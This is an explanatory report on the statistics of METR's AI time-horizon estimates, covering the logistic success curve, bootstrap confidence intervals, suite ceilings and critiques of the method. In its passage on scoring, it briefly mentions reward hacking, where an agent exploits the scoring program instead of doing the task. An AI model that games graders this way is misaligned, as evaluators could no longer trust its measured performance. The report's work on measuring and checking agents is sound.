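# Statistical uncertainty and task-suite ceilings in AI time-horizon estimates

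## How a time horizon is computed

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent here is a language model plus the software (a "scaffold") that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and continue from there. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, a statistical model of its test results predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The predicted success rate is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones.

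METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues. They credit the idea of rating AI by the length of human tasks to Richard Ngo, who wrote about it in 2023, and they added a way to measure it. They timed people on a fixed set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each agent's success rate fell to one half. Models quickly approach the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks as they improve, which makes it hard to put an early model and a recent one on the same scale. Using time horizons, Kwa and colleagues placed OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and its o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes.

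Time-horizon estimates have always had wide margins of error, which METR describes as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Each estimate uses only a list of tasks with human completion times, a record of the model's passes and failures, and a curve with two parameters, which helps explain the wide margins.

### The tasks

METR calls its fixed set of tasks a suite. The version of January 2026, known as TH1.1, has 228 tasks from three sources.

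| Source | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| HCAST | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model whose embeddings someone has scrambled |

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps from a programmer's daily work. Kwa and colleagues wrote it because the other two sources have no tasks shorter than about a minute, and GPT-3 fails every task in them. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) makes up most of the suite and covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. One nine-minute task in the original suite was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to write custom code for a graphics processor so that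 a program for testing trading strategies ran 30 times faster. RE-Bench is a small set of open-ended research problems in machine learning.

Many of the tasks are variants of one another, such as producing crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR calls a group of variants a task family. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 79 families in TH1.1. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, which matters for the weighting below.

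METR (2026) counts only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite of 170 tasks (TH1). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements, which included new tasks (TH2). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

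### Human times

Each task needs a human time, which is the working time a skilled person takes to complete it. For most tasks, METR gets this by paying professionals to make timed attempts, which it calls baselines. These professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and a bonus for succeeding and for being faster than the others. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically gets about four attempts.

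The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal (a few people are very slow) and because it predicted the agents' success better. They excluded failed attempts because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it sensible to give up early and move on to an easier task.

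If a task has no usable baseline, an expert's estimate is used instead. Such estimates cover 29% of the tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, including 26 of the 31 longest. Both baselines and estimates are noisy.

Two of the sources are timed differently. METR's staff did the SWAA baselines in a purpose-built web app because the usual set-up adds seconds of overhead, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours because the people who attempted those tasks had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could.

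A task's human time is how long it takes a competent person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. On issues from one of METR's own code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task may therefore take much less time for someone who knows the project.

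### Runs and scores

The agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now launches six, according to its web page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In each run, the agent works alone in the task environment until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

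A program scores the outcome, and each run counts as either a success or a failure in the horizon calculation. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For HCAST, this is the target the human baseliners had to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets the score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

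What remains is one number per task, the share of runs that succeeded: 0.5, say, if three runs out of six did.

### The curve

METR next fits a success curve, which gives the agent's probability of success *p* on a task of human time *t*:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and converts zero into one half. The logarithms are natural. They measure task lengths by ratio, so the step from one minute to two is the same size as the step from four hours to eight.

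There are two unknowns, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. This is easier to see if one rewrites the formula as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of failure are then (t/h)^β, so doubling the length of a task multiplies those odds by 2^β. They double if β = 1 and rise by about half if β = 0.6.

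To find *h* and β, METR picks the pair under which the observed results would have been most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all tasks of

w · (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where *S* is the observed success rate on a task and *w* is the task's weight. The weight is 1/√n for a task from a family of *n* tasks. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It is a compromise: with equal weights a big family of near-duplicates could dominate the fit, and with weights of 1/n the family would count no more than a single task.

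METR does this separately for each agent. Kwa and colleagues drew on item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. An item-response model uses the answers to estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together. METR instead uses human time as the difficulty, so it only has to estimate the agent's ability. This gives a result in minutes and hours rather than abstract ability points, and one agent's horizon does not shift because another agent did well. The drawback is that the method treats two tasks of equal human time as equally hard, although they can differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent.

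The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon without relying on the logistic formula. For a given population of tasks, p(t) is the agent's average probability of success on tasks with human time *t*. They assume that p(t) falls steadily as *t* rises. The *q*-time horizon is the value of *t* at which p(t) equals *q*. The logistic curve is one way to estimate p(t), but the definition allows others. Under this definition, a horizon always depends on both the agent and the population of tasks.

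### The 80% horizon

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, and it follows from the same two parameters. Set *p* to 0.8 in the rewritten formula. Then (t/h)^β must equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is one quarter, and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For any other probability *p*, put (1/p − 1) in place of the quarter.

Suppose an agent has *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6. It has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. To find the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, we multiply 12 hours by (1/4)^(1/0.6), which is about 0.099, and get about 1 hour 11 minutes. The curve gives a success rate of 66% for four-hour tasks and 40% for 24-hour tasks.

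The slope in this example is a round number, but the result is close to the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon slightly above one hour. That gap is wider than the one Kwa and colleagues found in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. By the formula, those ratios correspond to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. If Opus 4.6 had the same *h* and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be three hours.

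The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so anything that changes the curve's slope moves both figures. METR warns that an agent's improvement on hard tasks can lower its estimated 80% horizon. A suite like this can't measure 99% horizons. METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no scoring errors.

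### What a horizon is not

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a human would take to do the task. The most common misreading is that an agent with a 12-hour horizon works unattended for 12 hours. The agent's own working time does not enter the calculation, and the agent is typically several times faster than a human on tasks it completes. A series of short tasks also does not count as one long task, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

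A 50% success rate at a given task length means something between succeeding on half of all tasks of that length and having an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is one reason why a two-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over every task shorter than that. Another is that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

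A horizon measured on one kind of task does not apply to every other kind. When METR applied the method in other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Results also differ widely within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives its agents' success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though these tasks may well differ in length too. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, can be marked by a program and involve no colleagues.

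### Interval, ceiling and threshold

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method meant to cover the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. To calculate it, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data and refits the curve each time. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

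The suite ceiling is the task length above which a suite has too few tasks, or too few tasks that the agent fails, to estimate the agent's time horizon. Lee explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it cannot. Since May 2026, METR has stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

A threshold is a capability level at which a developer, evaluator or regulator has said that some conclusion or action follows, such as stricter safeguards. With a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, the published interval for Opus 4.6 would not show whether the model's time horizon was above or below it.

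## Why a few long tasks give a wide estimate

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, even though the test has 228 tasks and several runs on each. METR thinks the main source of uncertainty is the selection of tasks, rather than the choice of statistical method. Most of the 228 tasks add very little to the estimate for a strong agent, because the agent is almost certain to pass them.

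### What one task contributes

Suppose we know the slope β and only want to estimate the horizon *h*. If an agent with a horizon of about 12 hours passes a one-minute task, we learn almost nothing, since it would also have passed with a horizon of 6 or 24 hours. If it passes a 12-hour task, we have reason to raise the estimate.

Statisticians measure this with a quantity called Fisher information. For a single run, let *y* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the run is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to log h is β(y − p). One can think of this derivative as the pull of the run on the estimate. A success pulls log h up by β(1 − p), a failure pulls it down by βp, and the best estimate is where the pulls of all the runs cancel out. Fisher information is the average of the squared pull, which comes to

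information about log h = β² p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The slope matters because on a steep curve a small change in *h* changes the predicted success rate a lot, so each pass or failure is better evidence about *h*.

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, which is close to Opus 4.6, the weights look like this:

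| Human time of the task | Predicted success | Information, relative to a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99% | 3% |
| 1 minute | 98% | 7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 96% |

The 66 SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, together carry about as much weight as two 12-hour tasks. Tasks that an agent always fails are just as uninformative. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. With a slope of 1, an eight-hour task would then carry about 3% of the weight of a four-minute one.

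### A rule of thumb

Information adds up across independent tasks. If an agent makes one run on each of *n* tasks, and has an even chance on every one, the total is nβ²/4. The standard error of an estimate is roughly one over the square root of the information, so

standard error of log h ≈ 2/(β√n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Because the scale is logarithmic, the ends of the interval are the estimated horizon divided and multiplied by e^(3.92/(β√n)).

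If Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing each of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that last eight hours or more, a slope of 0.6 would give a standard error of 2 / (0.6 × √31) ≈ 0.60 in the natural log of the time horizon. The 95% interval would extend from the estimate by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.60) ≈ 3.2 in each direction, so a 12-hour estimate would have an interval from about 3.7 to 39 hours.

| Independent tasks at 50% | Factor each way, β = 0.6 | Factor each way, β = 1 |
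|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 31 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,300 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the slope. With the steeper curves of earlier models, around 30 well-placed tasks would be enough for an interval of a factor of two each way, while a slope of 0.6 requires nearly three times as many. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. An interval of 20% each way would therefore need about 1,300 tasks at a slope of 0.6, which is almost six times the size of the whole TH1.1 suite and more than 40 times the number of tasks in it that take eight hours or longer.

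One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are a bit more precise than either estimate alone, because both models attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard batch lowers both results.

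The rule of thumb is only an illustration, and METR does not use it to calculate its intervals. It leaves out tasks where the agent's chances of success are better or worse than even, and these make the true interval narrower. At a slope of 0.6, such tasks keep much of their weight. A one-hour task, for example, still counts for 60% as much as a 12-hour one. TH1.1 has many tasks of one to eight hours, which a count of the 31 longest misses.

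Accounting for other things the calculation omits would widen the interval. For example, results within a task family tend to be correlated. If 31 long tasks were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the interval would extend by a factor of 4.3 in each direction instead of 3.2.

Repeated runs do little to make up for the shortage of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task were unanimous, all passes or all failures. If every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% would be. The curve depends only on a task's length, and an agent with a predicted 50% chance at that length usually passes a given task consistently or fails it consistently.

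We can roughly estimate how much repeat runs help from GPT-5's three-way split near its own horizon, between tasks it always passed, always failed and sometimes passed. If we treat the mixed third as coin flips, the correlation between two runs on the same task is 2/3. By the standard formula for correlated observations, *m* runs are then worth m/(1 + (m − 1) × 2/3) independent ones. Six runs are worth about 1.4, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.5. For 31 tasks and a slope of 0.6, six runs per task would reduce the factor from 3.2 to 2.7. A new task is therefore much more useful than another run on an old one, but also much more expensive.

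### When the slope is unknown too

The rule also assumes that someone has told us the slope, whereas METR estimates it from the same results as the horizon. How much this costs depends on where the tasks are. In the two-parameter fit, the variance of log h grows by a factor of

1 + (d/s)²

where *d* is the distance, in logarithms, between the horizon and the average length of the informative tasks, and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of their lengths, also in logarithms. Both the average and the spread weight each task by p(1 − p). Ordinary linear regression works the same way, in that the fitted line is most certain in the middle of the data and less certain further out.

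When an agent's horizon is in the middle of the suite, with plenty of tasks on both sides, *d* is close to zero and not knowing the slope adds almost nothing to the variance. Suppose instead that the horizon is 12 hours, the informative tasks centre on two hours, and their typical spread is a factor of six. Then *d* equals *s*, the variance doubles, and an uncertainty of a factor of 3.2 each way grows to a factor of 5.3. For an agent near the top of the suite, this adds to the uncertainty from the shortage of long tasks. If the agent passes nearly every task, the data may not give a useful upper limit on its horizon.

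### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

The curve has only two parameters, so changing it at one end also moves the other. For example, two curves with different slopes can both pass through the same point, a 70% success rate on two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon is 4 hours 40 minutes and the 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes. A flatter slope of 0.6 raises the 50% horizon to 8 hours 13 minutes and lowers the 80% horizon to 49 minutes.

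Very easy tasks strongly influence which of these curves fits best, because the logistic curve predicts very few failures on short tasks. For a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it predicts a failure rate of 1 in 721 on one-minute tasks. People fail trivial tasks more often than that, at a rate METR puts between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, citing research on human reliability. Language models also fail easy tasks occasionally, and maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that gives those failures a very low probability. A failure with a predicted probability of 50% reduces the log-likelihood by 0.7, while one with a predicted probability of 1 in 721 reduces it by 6.6. A slope of 0.6 raises the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks to about 1 in 53 and lowers the penalty to 4.0. A few such failures can therefore be enough to flatten the whole curve.

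Easy tasks therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate of *h* if the slope is known, but an unexpected failure on one of them can change the slope, which changes *h*.

METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by editing the data so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the two horizons implies that the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9.

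It is awkward for a measure of ability to go down when the agent does better, but the problem is mostly confined to agents near the top of the suite. METR found that only Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop in its 50% horizon under this edit. Other agents fail more of the long tasks, and those failures limit how much the far end of the curve can move. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so it has little data to constrain the curve's slope for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

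Success on long tasks can flatten the curve too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model had the highest 50% horizon on record but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. These two figures imply a slope of just under 0.6. Opus 4.5 may have been no more reliable than its predecessors on half-hour tasks, but unexpected successes on long tasks would produce the same figures, so one would have to look at the results on half-hour tasks to find out.

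### The 14-task criticism

Just after METR published that result, Shashwat Goel wrote the best-known criticism of the chart, *How to game the METR plot*. He liked the idea of measuring task length but thought people were reading far too much into the numbers. During 2025 the best models' horizons had risen from about one hour to about four, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. He thought investors and AI safety researchers were making large decisions based on those 14 tasks.

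Goel's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the method. METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes, though it passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, which on its own would suggest a longer horizon. The estimate came out lower because the model failed every task that takes two to four hours. There were only six of these, and most were cybersecurity contests. Goel suspected that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training its models on this kind of work, since AI companies regarded hacking skills as dangerous. If he is right, the 59-minute estimate partly reflects Anthropic's training policy on cybersecurity.

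He is right that six tasks are very few, but that also makes the failures weak evidence that the curve is wrong. A curve with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 predicts a 25% success rate on three-hour tasks. The chance of failing six independent ones is 0.75⁶, or 18%, and it is higher if several of them need the same skill. The remaining eight tasks, between one and two hours long, are also weak evidence. If each is either always passed or always failed, eight tasks can only measure a success rate near 60% to within about 34 percentage points either way, a range that includes the 40% the curve predicts at 90 minutes.

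Goel also argued that a developer could raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. The topics of the tasks are public, most tasks in the relevant range involve cybersecurity or machine learning, and companies train heavily on both. Passing one or two more tasks would noticeably raise the score. The information formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Turning one failure into a success adds β to the total pull, and dividing by the information nβ²/4 shows that log h rises by about 4/(βn). With 14 tasks, one more success raises the horizon by about a third at a slope of 1, and by about 60% at a slope of 0.6. These are upper limits, since the other tasks in the suite also constrain the curve.

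Something similar happened with Opus 4.6 on other tasks. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was within 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100% on four tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed half the time or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is particularly good at this type of optimisation problem. If so, strength in one narrow kind of work moved the estimate by almost five hours without any gaming.

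Finally, Goel argued that the steady exponential trend is nearly a product of the method. He took only each model's overall score and the list of task lengths, assumed a constant slope of 0.7, and got the same trend. A METR employee, speaking for themselves, replied in the comments that the logistic curve isn't responsible, and showed that a cruder curve also gives exponential growth. They instead attributed the growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on the tasks improving at a roughly constant rate. Models also consistently do worse on the longer tasks, which matters because a single horizon would otherwise be a poor summary of the results.

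The overall score is enough to recover the horizon because of how METR built the suite. The trend is still not a tautology, since the horizons would have stopped rising if models had stopped improving for six months. Goel also accepted in the discussion that the choice of a logistic curve probably didn't matter for the trend.

He had also suspected that task length predicts success well only if the very short SWAA tasks are included. A commenter reran the analysis without them. Each doubling of task length still lowered the models' average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the original, but length explained 51% of the variance, down from 83%. Someone who had worked on the suite pointed out that a narrower range of lengths would account for part of that drop. If every task took 47 minutes, for example, length would explain none of the variance.

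METR's staff mostly agreed with him about the number of tasks. One of the original authors commented that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of his list of ways in which people overrate time horizons. In a follow-up note for METR, he wrote that about 170 tasks had been adequate at first, but that the shortage of tasks of two hours or more was becoming a problem. He defended the small suite by saying that tasks and baselines are very expensive, and that the paper aimed to measure the long-run trend rather than the exact horizon of any one model.

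METR's estimates used all 170 tasks, and those outside the one-to-four-hour range make the fit more precise. Goel's criticism is sometimes overstated, as when The Decoder wrote that the test "only covers 14 samples". Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* estimated horizons using only tasks of similar length to the horizon, and found somewhat wider intervals and a similar overall trend. The extra precision of METR's method comes from assuming that success follows a logistic curve from seconds to hours. If that assumption fails, as it may have for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

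### What a 99% horizon would take

For work that needs high reliability, people naturally ask for the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. One could calculate this from the existing curve, but the result depends too heavily on the slope to count as a measurement. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 20 seconds if the slope were 0.6 and a little over seven minutes if it were 1, a twenty-fold difference. The slope moved from 0.6 to above 0.9 when METR edited the results of some easy tasks.

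The alternative is to measure a 99% success rate directly, by testing the agent on enough tasks in each band of task lengths. With 30 tasks in a band, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of a perfect score, but an agent that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 21% chance. A perfect score on 300 tasks is much better evidence that the success rate is at least 99%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would get one only about 5% of the time. This agrees with METR's estimate of about 300 tasks per band, although METR does not explain how it got that number. If each band were a factor of four wide, covering TH1.1's range from one second to 30 hours would take nine bands, or 2,700 tasks.

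The tasks would also have to differ from each other. An agent that fails 1% of the time probably fails on particular kinds of task, and 300 variations on a few themes could miss those kinds entirely. Scoring would have to be almost perfect too. If 2% of the tasks in a suite are broken or unfair, no agent can score above 98%, and METR points out that every model's 99% horizon would then be measured as zero.

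For current agents, measuring horizons at higher success rates would require very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. METR expects these horizons to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends have been so alike. This is an extrapolation, and the agreement between the two trends is weaker support than two separate measurements would be, because both figures for a model come from one curve.

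## What the bootstrap intervals measure and leave out

If METR wrote a second suite of the same size and kind, timed people on it and ran the agent again, it would get a different horizon. Repeating this with twenty suites would show how much the estimate varies. METR has only one suite, so it imitates new ones by drawing tasks at random from it, a method called the bootstrap. METR's version is hierarchical because it draws task families first, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task.

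### One round of resampling

For each agent, a round has four steps:

1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, with replacement, so that some families come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each of those tasks, draw with replacement from the agent's recorded runs.
4. Recompute the family weights, fit the success curve and write down the horizon.

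Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and estimated a time horizon from each. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these estimates.

A toy suite of three families shows how far the result can move. Suppose an agent has made four runs on each of these tasks:

| Family | Human time | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 15 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| Data cleaning | 30 minutes | 3 of 4 |
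| Security | 2 hours | 0 of 4 |
| Machine learning | 4 hours | 3 of 4 |
| Machine learning | 8 hours | 2 of 4 |

If we fix the slope at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the weighted fit gives a horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes.

Suppose the first round draws machine learning twice and data cleaning once. In the machine learning draws, the four-hour task comes up three times, with 3, 4 and 3 passes, and the eight-hour task comes up once, with one pass. In the data cleaning draw, the 15-minute task comes up twice, with four passes each time. The security task, which the agent always failed, is absent, and the horizon rises to about 11 hours. If the next round draws security twice and data cleaning once, with the original results, the horizon is a little over half an hour.

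The three levels of resampling represent different sources of chance variation. Resampling families simulates the choice of which kinds of work to put in the suite. Resampling tasks simulates the choice of versions within a family, such as which sizes of crossword to include. Resampling runs simulates the agent's inconsistency from one attempt to the next.

In the toy suite, any given family is missing from 30% of rounds. With the 79 families of TH1.1, this rises to about 37%, so the interval will be wide if an estimate depends heavily on one family.

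Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, wrote for METR that reproducing the whole analysis takes something like 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the bootstrap intervals. He gave this amount of computing as one reason for keeping the simple logistic curve.

### The interval for Claude Opus 4.5

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite (TH1) was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or from just under two hours to about 21. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end, even as a ratio. This was not true of earlier models, as the figures that METR published in January 2026 show:

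| Agent | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28 to 94 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 81 to 411 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The factor below the estimate hardly changes until the last row, while the factor above it rises steadily with the horizon. TH1 has many tasks shorter than five hours, and the agent's successes on them keep the estimate from falling far in any round. But TH1 has only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so in some rounds most of the agent's failures on long tasks drop out, and the fitted curve falls to 50% only at a much greater length. With the additional long tasks in TH1.1, the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

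Kwa, if anything, understated the uncertainty when he said he could not tell 3.5 hours from 6.5 for this model. If we treat each side of the interval as 1.96 standard errors on the log scale, 3.5 hours is about 0.65 standard errors below the estimate and 6.5 hours is about 0.4 above it. Statisticians do not normally rule out a value unless it is about two standard errors from the estimate.

The ends of the interval are a bit noisy. METR has published three versions of this interval, with upper ends of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes. The random draws differ each time METR runs the procedure, and the upper end depends on a few extreme rounds.

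According to Kwa, the lower end means that if one redrew the harder tasks at random, the code would return an estimate below 1 hour 49 minutes 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore describes how much the estimate would change with a new set of tasks from the same population, not the much smaller change if METR reran the agent on the same tasks.

### Why more runs barely narrow the interval

Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of agent-task pairs, all the runs had the same result. The third level of resampling, which redraws the runs, changes nothing for these pairs. If an agent passed a task six times out of six, every redraw also gives six passes.

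With six runs per task and the correlation of about 2/3 implied by GPT-5's results, differences between tasks would account for about 92% of the variance in task scores, and differences between runs for the other 8%. On the log scale, doubling the number of runs per task to twelve would narrow the interval by about 2%, while doubling the number of independent tasks would narrow it by 29%.

Nguyen and Fithian allow for this agreement in one of their own models by adding a parameter for the correlation between runs. This parameter reduces the influence of agent-task pairs with many runs, because most of those runs add little new information.

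The bootstrap slightly understates the uncertainty from runs. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time, and resampling those runs then produces only passes, as if success were certain. But since runs contribute so little to the total uncertainty, this hardly affects the interval.

### When few families matter

A bootstrap works best with many independent units. TH1.1 has 79 families, but a strong agent's horizon estimate depends mostly on the smaller number of families with tasks near that horizon.

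Bootstrap intervals for a simple average over a few independent units are too narrow. If an estimate depended on only ten families, the standard small-sample correction would make the interval about 22% wider on the log scale, so a factor of 3 in each direction would become a factor of 3.8. A horizon is not a simple average, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the problem.

Resampling at every level also makes the intervals too wide. A recorded score of three passes out of four already includes some luck, and redrawing the runs adds luck again. The same happens when METR redraws tasks within a family. In a simple nested average, the procedure counts the variation at the lower levels roughly twice.

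It is hard to tell from theory which of these errors is larger for METR's suite. One could find out by simulating many suites for an agent with a known horizon and counting how often the interval contains that horizon.

### Comparing two models

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, a common way to compare them, is too strict a test even when the errors in the two estimates are independent.

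If two models each have an interval of a factor of two in each direction, the intervals overlap unless one horizon is more than four times the other. But two independent errors are rarely both extreme and in opposite directions, so a ratio of about 2.7 is enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

In METR's TH1 figures, the intervals for Claude Opus 4 (44 to 144 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (110 to 1,268 minutes) overlap, but the estimate for Opus 4.5 is 3.4 times as high. If we calculate standard errors from the upper side of Opus 4's interval and the lower side of Opus 4.5's, and assume independence, the difference is statistically significant because a ratio of 3.0 would be enough.

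The errors are not independent, because both models attempt the same tasks, and this makes comparisons more precise still. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete. For the difference between two log horizons, the variance is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance term measures how much the errors move together. If the errors of the two models above had a correlation of 0.7, a ratio of about 2.0 would be enough to tell them apart.

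The published intervals don't measure the uncertainty in the ratio of two models' horizons, because METR resamples each model separately. A proper comparison would use the same random draw of task families and tasks for both models, fit both curves, and record the ratio of the horizons. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives an interval for the true ratio. If that interval excludes 1, there is good evidence that one model has the longer horizon on this kind of task. METR publishes the run data, so outsiders can make this comparison.

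METR made a simpler paired comparison when it changed the software it uses to run its evaluations. It had built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the change affected the results, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) |
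| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) |
| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) |

Every pair of intervals overlaps heavily, so someone who only looked at these would conclude that the platform makes no detectable difference. METR instead used a paired t-test. For each task, it subtracted the model's success rate on Inspect from its success rate on Vivaria. The test statistic is

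t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of tasks. A task that is hard on both platforms gives a difference near zero, so the large variation in difficulty between tasks drops out.

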